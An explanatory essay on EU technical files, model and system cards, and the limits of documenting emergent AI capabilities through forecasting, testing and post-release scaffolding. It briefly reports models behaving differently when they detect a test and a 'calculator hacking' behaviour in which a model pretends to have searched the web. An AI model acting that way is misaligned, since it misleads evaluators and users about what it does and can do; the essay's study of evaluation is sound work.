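# Emergent capabilities in deployed AI systems and the limits of technical files and model cards

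## What technical files and model cards are for

A technical file is the set of documents a manufacturer uses to show that a product complies with the law. A model card is a short public document that describes an AI model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card is a longer public report, often hundreds of pages, on a released model's safety tests and safeguards. All three describe a product as its maker understood it around the time of release. This limits what they can tell readers about AI models, because users keep discovering what a model can do for months after release, and developers keep changing it.

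### The technical file

The technical file comes from European Union product-safety law. For many kinds of goods, that law sets "essential requirements" and lets the manufacturer choose how to meet them. The file holds the proof that the product meets them. *Preparing technical documentation*, official EU guidance for businesses, tells manufacturers to write the file before the product goes on sale. It must include at least a description of the product, an analysis of its risks, the technical standards used and the user instructions. Market surveillance authorities, the national inspectors of goods on sale, can ask to see the file, usually for ten years. The manufacturer also needs it to affix the CE marking, which declares that the product conforms to EU rules.

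Under the European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices, the manufacturer of a device such as a pacemaker must draw up a technical file that lets an outsider judge whether the device conforms, and must keep it up to date. In a large company, many departments contribute. BSI's *Technical documentation*, from the British standards body, mentions quality assurance, manufacturing, regulatory affairs, research, clinical and safety staff. For riskier devices, a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to check products, examines the evidence and issues a certificate. Authorities may demand the whole file or a summary. Patients have no general right to read it, but an authority that believes a device has caused damage must, on request, help the injured patient obtain the documents. The manufacturer must keep the documents for ten years after the last unit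 goes on the market, or fifteen if the device is an implant. The older directive required only five years for ordinary devices, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers. In 2025 the Commission proposed lightening the device rules in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies the same method to software. Its high-risk category covers AI systems that have a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or that are safety parts of a regulated product. Under the July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the developer of a high-risk system must write a technical file before release and keep it up to date, for national authorities and notified bodies to assess. An annex lists the contents, and smaller firms may fill in a simplified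 form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, the developer must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market, whereas for a pacemaker the period starts when the last unit is sold. These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national supervisors were running late.

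The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products by other firms. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of such a model to prepare a technical file on its training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it on request to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for AI) and to national authorities. The developer must also prepare documentation that gives firms that want to build on the model "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations". The public receives only a summary of the training content, and officials must keep what they obtain confidential. Developers who publish a model's parameters and architecture under a free and open licence need not prepare the technical file or the documentation for other firms, unless the model belongs to the most capable class, which the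 Act calls models with systemic risk.

### Model cards and system cards

Model cards began as a proposal by researchers, not as a legal requirement. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), by a group mostly at Google, started from failures that had been discovered in existing systems. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Such errors came to light only after the products were in use, when the people affected spoke up. Any documentation that came with the models gave buyers very little information.

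"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a record of one to two pages under nine headings, including basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Developers were to break the results down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and race, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some people. The card also listed the model's version and its differences from earlier versions, so that readers could tell which version had a known bug. The two example cards covered a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. A typical warning in the proposal is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are the word-pieces into which software cuts text). A page or two can cover most of what matters about such narrow tools, but so short a list of warnings would not be enough for a language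 model that drafts contracts and repairs code.

Model cards have become common. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people download a model. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model's decisions would use its card to seek remedies, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than those affected.

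Developers of the most capable general-purpose models now publish system cards, which describe the dangerous abilities the developer tested for, the results, and the safeguards it put in place. Publication is voluntary in most places, although some US states have begun to legislate, so the developer largely decides which tests to report and in how much detail. Technical files, unlike system cards, are not open to the public, but a regulator can compel a company to produce them.

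### A model, a system and the firms that handle them

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of its architecture (the layout of the calculation) and its trained parameters (the numbers set by training). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. For example, a software company might build a recruitment tool by combining a language model with a standing instruction to compare applicants with a job description, a link to the folder of CVs, a filter that removes names, and a screen that shows a recruiter a ranked list. The same model with other components could be a tutor or a coding assistant.

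The boundary between a model and a system is disputed. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found that laws often define a model only in relation to a system, or define a special kind, such as the general-purpose model, without saying what a model is. Their cases show why the boundary matters. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the material. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Those changes did not affect whatever data the model had already absorbed. The European Commission's guidance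 says that AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, typically contain a general-purpose model, and it treats them as systems because they usually have an interface.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the AI Act's definitions for each firm in the chain. The company that trains the language model and offers it under its own name is a provider, whether or not it charges. The software company is a downstream provider because it integrates a model into a system. It is also the provider of the recruitment tool, which is a high-risk system, so the company must write a technical file for it. The employer who uses the tool to sift applications is a deployer. A company can hold more than one of these roles, since a firm that builds a product on its own model is also a downstream provider.

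So what the recruiter sees as one product has two files, and the file on the tool depends in part on what the model's provider has passed on. The software company did not train the model and can examine it only as far as the provider allows. The European Commission's *Recital 101* gives this dependence as the reason for making model providers document their models for others, because downstream firms need to understand a model's capabilities both to build it into their products and to meet their own legal duties. The Digital Omnibus now requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information, capabilities and technical access the suppliers will give.

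An employer that uses a general chat assistant to rank job applicants may turn it into a high-risk system and become its provider. The original provider must then hand over documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out a change to high-risk use.

### Capability, behaviour and the two senses of "emergent"

A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it competently and equips it well, whereas behaviour is what it usually does. Suppose the language model inside the recruitment tool can tell fairly accurately from a cover letter whether the applicant has dyslexia. The tool ranks applicants and never mentions dyslexia, so this capability does not show in its behaviour, but an applicant would still want somebody to know about it.

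The AI Act defines neither word. It does define the performance of a system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so the recruitment tool performs well if it ranks applicants well. Anything else the model inside could do falls outside the definition. The Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". An ability that nobody has found has not been recorded, so it cannot raise this threshold.

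Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A tester who asks the model once whether an applicant has dyslexia may get a refusal. Another tester might get a correct answer most of the time by rephrasing the question, supplying worked examples, letting the model try twenty times, or fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. A successful test therefore proves that the capability exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is absent, because other methods or more time might have brought it out.

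"Emergent" has two meanings. In the older research sense, a capability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of the model guess at random about dyslexia, but versions past some size guess well. In the sense that matters for documentation, a capability is emergent if nobody found or predicted it before release. A capability can be emergent in one sense but not the other. Testers may catch a capability that jumps with size well before the model is released, and the file can then list it. A capability that grew steadily from one model to the next may still surprise everyone because nobody thought to test for it. Below, "emergent" has the documentation sense unless stated otherwise.

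### What an accurate record depends on

The developer writes a technical file from tests made before release and must then keep it up to date. This is fairly manageable for a pacemaker, because the maker knows when it has changed the design. The device regulation requires the maker to account for such changes in good time. It also requires the file to include a plan for monitoring devices after sale, since they can behave unexpectedly in use. A language model's file can go out of date even when the model's parameters stay the same, because a user may find a prompt that brings out a new capability. The AI Act allows for change. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that may adapt after deployment, and it defines post-market monitoring as the provider's own collection of experience from use. But the duty to update the file takes effect only if someone notices something to add.

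An accurate record therefore depends on five steps, and the file will be wrong if any of them fails. The steps in the dyslexia example are as follows.

1. The capability appears. The model may have had it all along, or a new tool, a cleverer prompt or an update by the developer may have brought it.
2. Someone notices it: a recruiter, an outside researcher, the software company or the model's provider. The recruiter may see it and think nothing of it.
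3. It counts as a reason to update. The provider has to judge whether the discovery obliges it to change the file, or is only a curious fact about a product that it has not touched.
4. Someone records it against the right version. If the provider serves several versions of the model, a correct note in the wrong entry misleads whoever relies on it.
5. The record reaches someone who can act. The model's provider can retrain the model, the software company can block such questions, the employer can stop using the tool, and an authority can step in, but each of them has to hear of it first.

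## Whether new capabilities can be predicted before release

If a developer could predict everything a model will be able to do, the technical file could be complete on the day of release. Some researchers try to make such predictions by studying small models and extrapolating to larger ones, which would let a developer learn of a capability before paying to train the model that has it. Others test a finished model on a limited sample of prompts and extrapolate to the millions it will receive from users. Both approaches have had some success, mostly with capabilities people had already thought to look for.

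### Abilities that appear abruptly with scale

Language models are trained to predict the next token of a text, and researchers measure their progress by the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, so they can estimate it for a model they have not yet built. Performance on particular tasks is harder to estimate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models do no better than chance and models past some size do much better. It calls such abilities emergent, in the older research sense that the later debate also uses.

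GPT-3, an early family of OpenAI models, got almost nothing right on a test of short sums until the version with 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google family, began to improve on such sums at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from history to law, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while models of 70 to 280 billion scored clearly above it. Some prompting techniques also helped only in larger models. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers to maths problems only at around 100 billion parameters.

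Developers can measure a model's failure correctly but misjudge its cause. This happened with the Word in Context benchmark, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later beat chance when scaled up to 540 billion parameters, so that explanation did not hold up.

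A reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the scoring produced many of the jumps. Benchmarks often give credit only for an answer that is right from start to finish. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and a task needs L correct tokens in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing the task is p^L. For a task of ten tokens:

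| Accuracy per token | Chance of ten correct tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Plotted against model size, the left-hand column improves steadily, while the right-hand column goes from nearly constant failure to nearly constant success within a size or two. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge is not true of real text, but it still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

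"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tests whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way outputs are scored. Four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When answers were scored as right or wrong, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by the number of tokens that separated them from the correct answer, performance rose smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models, which had seemed unable to do the sums at all, beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The paper also produced a jump in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported one, by switching to an all-or-nothing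 score.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergence were artefacts, not that emergence never happens. Other researchers have since found jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, rises sharply once the loss drops below a threshold, even when the score is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. But *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that claims of emergence rest on assumptions nobody has conclusively verified: that the ability is new, that the model is not reciting its training data, and that simpler models lack the ability.

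Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a different explanation from either camp. They trained hundreds of small models of various sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The models had to add numbers longer than any they had seen in training. At many sizes they split into two clusters, one that had learned to do this and one that had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Researchers usually train only one model at each size because training is expensive, so they will see a jump whenever a run happens to land in the successful cluster.

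The same split appeared in a real language model. Zhao and her co-authors made 80 copies of Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset the final layers of each, and continued training. Some copies scored near zero on MMLU because they had not relearned the multiple-choice format, while others reached or passed the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of a version three times as large all scored around 25% or higher. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the choice of metric alone cannot explain it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports equally sharp and random changes during training, in models of 14 to 410 million parameters with ten random seeds at each size. If larger models behave in the same way, a forecast can give only the probability that a training run will produce a skill,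 and a test of one model is weaker evidence than it seems about another model trained the same way.

### Why a smooth curve does not settle what to write

Even if Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are right about every case, the writer of a technical file still has a problem, because the file has to describe performance on whole tasks. A firm that wants a model to write working programs, or to copy ten-digit product codes into customs forms, needs to know how often the entire program or code is correct. It learns little from knowing that the model gets 95% of tokens right. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point that people care about the all-or-nothing score in many practical and policy settings.

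In principle, the developer could forecast the accuracy per token and calculate the success rate on a whole task from it, but the calculation magnifies small errors. A developer who expects 0.95 and gets 0.99 will write that the model completes a ten-token task 60% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. For a hundred-token task, the forecast would be 0.6% and the true figure 37%. The developer must also know how many tokens have to be right, which has no clear answer for a program that could be written correctly in many ways.

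Above all, predicting a capability requires someone to think of the task. Even if models improve smoothly at spotting dyslexia in cover letters, developers cannot predict that ability from the trend unless they test for it.

### Forecasts from smaller models

Average performance across many tasks is fairly easy to predict. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) describes experiments that predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within 0.05% of its true value, using a twentieth of the computing power. But a technical file needs results on individual tasks, which are harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined that study's 46 tasks individually. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, it fell with size, rose and then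 fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. The pattern also depended on the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance followed a smooth curve for one group's models but went up and down for another's.

Snell and his co-authors took on the hardest case, a task on which every existing model is still guessing. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task brings the skill out at an earlier stage of development, and that more fine-tuning data brings it out earlier still. Their method uses this as follows:

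1. They took saved intermediate versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, these versions were at or near chance on four benchmarks.
2. They fine-tuned each version on varying amounts of data for the task, and found the loss at which performance began to rise.
3. They fitted a curve, E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C. Here D is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the loss at which the skill appears, and k, α and C are constants.
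4. They extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The value there is the forecast: the loss at which a model will have the skill without any fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues then checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks the forecast fell within the margin they had set, 0.1 units of loss. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the method worked with about a quarter of the computing power needed to reach the skill, while on CommonsenseQA and a test of grammar it took about half. A developer whose next model will use ten times the computing power of the last would therefore get no reliable warning from this method. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI, by contrast, has forecast performance across a thousandfold increase in computing power, but on skills that its smaller models had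 already begun to show.

The researchers also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but nobody has trained such a model on the same data, so the forecast has not been tested. They also don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that further training would have produced anyway, or it may draw out an ability that the small model already has. In the second case, the small model's technical file should list the skill too, because a capability is what a model can do with good elicitation.

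Work from 2026 has done more for the foundations of capability forecasting than for the forecasts themselves. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show that loss follows a smooth curve as model size changes, even for models of 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one graphics processor. However, the curve did not appear when only four training settings were tried at each size, and it became accurate only with 256. They build on an earlier finding that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, but they add that researchers often cannot predict what those capabilities will be. They also warn that small errors accumulate when researchers extrapolate the loss.

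*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports a more precise forecast on a much smaller scale. Howe trained 30 small language models that were identical except for their random seeds, and tried to predict when each would learn induction, the skill of continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. A simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, forms first. The time at which it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the warning typically came about 15% of the training run in advance. Howe then tried to make the rule fail by using an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful in itself. The rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs that he had prevented from learning induction, while a stricter version raised none.

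These methods all need a named task. The method of Snell and his co-authors requires training examples of that task, and Howe's requires knowing which internal component comes before it. The forecasts are therefore most useful for dangerous skills listed in advance, such as help with making weapons, where even a short warning is valuable. They help little with a capability that is emergent in the documentation sense, because nobody has listed it.

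### What a failed test can support

After training, the developer can test the model itself. If the model's true success rate on a task is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see only failures in n attempts can rule out, with 95% confidence, any success rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate they cannot rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

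| Trials, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Successes at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 259,000 |
| 100 | 3% | about 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 3 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. Still, a model that succeeds a quarter of the time could fail ten trials out of ten, which may look like a clear result in a report. For larger tests, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so testers who wanted to rule out a rate above one success in a million uses would need about three million trials without a success.

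A model can have a useful capability even if its success rate is low. If it succeeds 3% of the time, a user who tries 100 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success. That may be good enough for someone who wants a program and can test each attempt by running it.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the uses that the developer cares about. A hundred attempts at one prompt measure only that prompt's success rate, and another wording might succeed most of the time. A hundred questions written from ten templates provide less evidence than a hundred separately written ones. Small test sets can also miss rare successes. On a hundred questions, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero, which is partly why the small GPT-3 models had seemed unable to add. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so their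 results may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Extrapolating from tests to deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to get more information from each test prompt. Testers have the model answer the same prompt many times to estimate its elicitation probability, the share of answers that show the behaviour. A single answer can easily miss a behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers. Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a large deployment will contain more extreme prompts than a small test.

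One method uses a small test to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce an unwanted output. It converts each of the ten highest probabilities in the test into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the scores against the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the estimate for the larger set.

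Researchers tested a method for forecasting deployment risk from small samples, using questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 questions for each substance. Small samples of these represented pre-release testing, and larger ones represented deployment. Forecasts for 90,000 questions based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores did so in 72%. Underestimates are the more serious mistake in a safety document because they reassure people who should be worried. The researchers also found that the overall risk could be high even when no single question was likely to get a dangerous answer, because many small chances add up.

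This experiment differs from a real release in several ways. Most of the measurements concerned the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which takes less computation to calculate than the chance of any useful answer. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, while popular models answer billions of prompts a day. Most importantly, the test questions and the deployment questions came from the same source. Real users change their prompts when the first ones fail, and they use models in ways that the testers did not sample.

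Later work has reduced the computation needed to measure rare behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a model towards harmful answers, so that rare ones become common, and then correcting the estimate for the steering. *PosteriorBench* (2026) describes the related problem of finding likely examples of a given behaviour that is too rare for ordinary sampling to be practical. In both cases the researcher has to specify the behaviour first.

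OpenAI has tried to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted misbehaviour in 20 categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After release, the same grader examined real traffic so the company could check its forecasts. The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations.

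The researchers first tested whether replay could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common, counting only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its predictions were correct 84% of the time across all categories. For disallowed content, the only category where a comparison with OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts was possible, replay's predictions were correct 92% of the time, against 54% for the standard set. For GPT-5.4, however, replay's forecasts of the actual rates were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between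 the replay and the live service, which they think engineers can reduce.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can find a behaviour nobody had listed. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search over simulated conversations from before that release would have caught it. However, this was a single, fairly common behaviour, and they made the check in hindsight.

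Replay tests a model on the kinds of requests people already make, so it measures behaviour better than capability. If no one in the old conversations asked about dyslexia, the new model's skill at detecting it would probably not show. The study also left out business accounts and the interface other firms use to build on the model, where the recruitment tool's traffic would be. Even a study this large can miss rare events. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is roughly 10%.

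Outside testers do not have the private conversations, but they can run a rougher version of the method. For each model, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

### Wording that a file can defend

If a model never shows a capability in a test, the result supports saying only that the capability was not found under those conditions, not that it is absent. The technical file or model card has to state the conditions so that readers can tell how much the result covers. These include the model version, the prompts and their source, any tools or fine-tuning, the number of questions, the number of attempts at each question, and the scoring rule.

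For the model in the recruitment tool, the software company could defend an entry like this: "We gave this version of the model 100 cover letters by different applicants with dyslexia and asked once per letter, in one fixed wording and without tools or fine-tuning, whether the applicant had a learning difficulty. It identified none. For letters like these and this wording, the success rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. We did not test other wordings or repeated attempts." A recruiter with a better prompt could quickly disprove a broader claim that the model cannot infer health conditions from applications.

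An entry in a technical file or model card that forecasts a capability by extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000 should give both numbers, the method's typical error, and the assumption that users will write prompts like those in the test. If a user then finds the capability in some other way, the entry is still true, and the software company can see which of the entry's conditions no longer matches how people use the tool.

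## How a released model gains capabilities

The recruiter can get more out of a released model by writing a better prompt. The software company can connect the recruitment tool to the web, or pay for the model to work longer on each application. Customers can train the model further, its provider can swap in a new version, and anyone can set several copies to work on one problem. Any of these six changes can give a model new capabilities after its provider has finished the technical file, and most of them leave its trained parameters, called weights, unchanged.

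### How large the gains can be

A calculator improves a model's arithmetic and a web browser improves its answers about recent events, but ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a quiz are not the same size of gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute, the computing power they spend on training, to get the same result without the improvement. The calculation has four steps:

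1. Measure the performance p of a model that its developers trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the improvement to a model with the same C and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the improvement.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Davidson and his co-authors used results from other researchers' papers instead of running their own experiments, so they could often find only a lower limit for C′. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

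| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning to use five tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | The same |
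| A scaffold in which copies of the model share out a task | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | The same |

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, and the cheapest cases, below 0.01%, would cost less than $5,000. A great many organisations can pay for the improvements, though few can pay for the training. The paper therefore suggests a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin at a capability level below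 the one developers consider dangerous.

Davidson and his co-authors have little confidence in any single estimate but trust the overall picture. A tool that improves a model's score on one benchmark as much as twenty times the training compute would does not improve the model as much overall, because extra training helps with almost everything, while a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic.

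*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a newer measurement of how much capability models gain when developers train them to work through a problem at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored as well as its probable predecessor, GPT-4o, would have with about nine times the training compute. Across several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. For Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI could separate the effects of the extra training and the longer thinking, which contributed about equally. A user can buy the longer thinking at any time after release. These figures depend on guesses about which earlier model the developers built each reasoning model from.

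Using more tokens at inference can make up for less training compute, but only up to a point. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models trained with different amounts of compute. To reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about fourteen times as many tokens (1.6 million against 111,300). He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, so the ratio is rough. In every period he examined, performance stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens.

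### Prompts and methods that users find

Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning require only a different prompt, so anyone can use them with a model that is already on sale. Users also develop longer procedures. In March 2026, Epoch AI confirmed the first solution to one of its FrontierMath Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematical problems. The task was to construct large hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) that avoid a certain pattern, which mathematicians had failed to do for years. According to AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved it under the guidance of two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had developed their prompting workflow on similar earlier problems.

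AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that three other models solved the same problem once they ran in a general scaffold. Ordinary software can therefore replace some of an expert prompter's skill, letting people use capabilities they would not have known how to prompt for.

Users control this route completely. If they work on the provider's own service, the provider can search their conversations but often cannot tell which answers were correct. For example, if a recruiter's new prompt makes the model guess from cover letters which applicants have dyslexia, the provider can see the guesses, but only someone who knows the applicants can judge whether they are right. If users run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own machines, the provider does not see the conversations.

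### Scaffolds and tools

The clearest recent measurement of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of moves an AI needs with the number people need. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same set of games with two scaffolds (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations, a technique called compaction.

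| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures are 62.7% and 99.9%. Within each row of the table, only the scaffold changed, and the gap is large in every row. A bigger budget cannot explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter run cost less at every level of effort. For the best scores, the cost fell from about $26,000 to about $19,000.

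OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official software deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the later results for Astra come from ARC Prize itself.

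ARC Prize has good reasons to keep the Standard harness, which allows like-for-like comparisons between companies, and it now publishes both figures. But the higher figure is the better record of Astra's capability. Readers also have to check that two scores come from the same harness before comparing them. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that the press, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

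Elaborate scaffolds do not always help. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave AI agents 24 hours to work on machine-learning competitions. Their own scaffold was a single session in which the model could read and write files, run programs, and check how much time it had left. They compared it with four published systems that add search procedures, memory stores or teams of agents. With the strongest models, the simple session matched or beat all four. The only elaborate system to beat it did so with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, by a margin that could be chance. Letting the model run its own code, instead of only writing it, made by far the largest difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compared three scaffolds on questions for AI assistants, also found that extra structure often brought no matching gain in accuracy.

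A technical file can cover much of this with a few facts, such as whether the tested model could run programs, use the web and remember earlier steps. But the developer cannot test every tool in advance, partly because models now write their own. In another ARC-AGI-3 setup, where Astra could run code, it wrote search programs and planners for each game, and for one maze game it added a program that predicted the patrols' movements.

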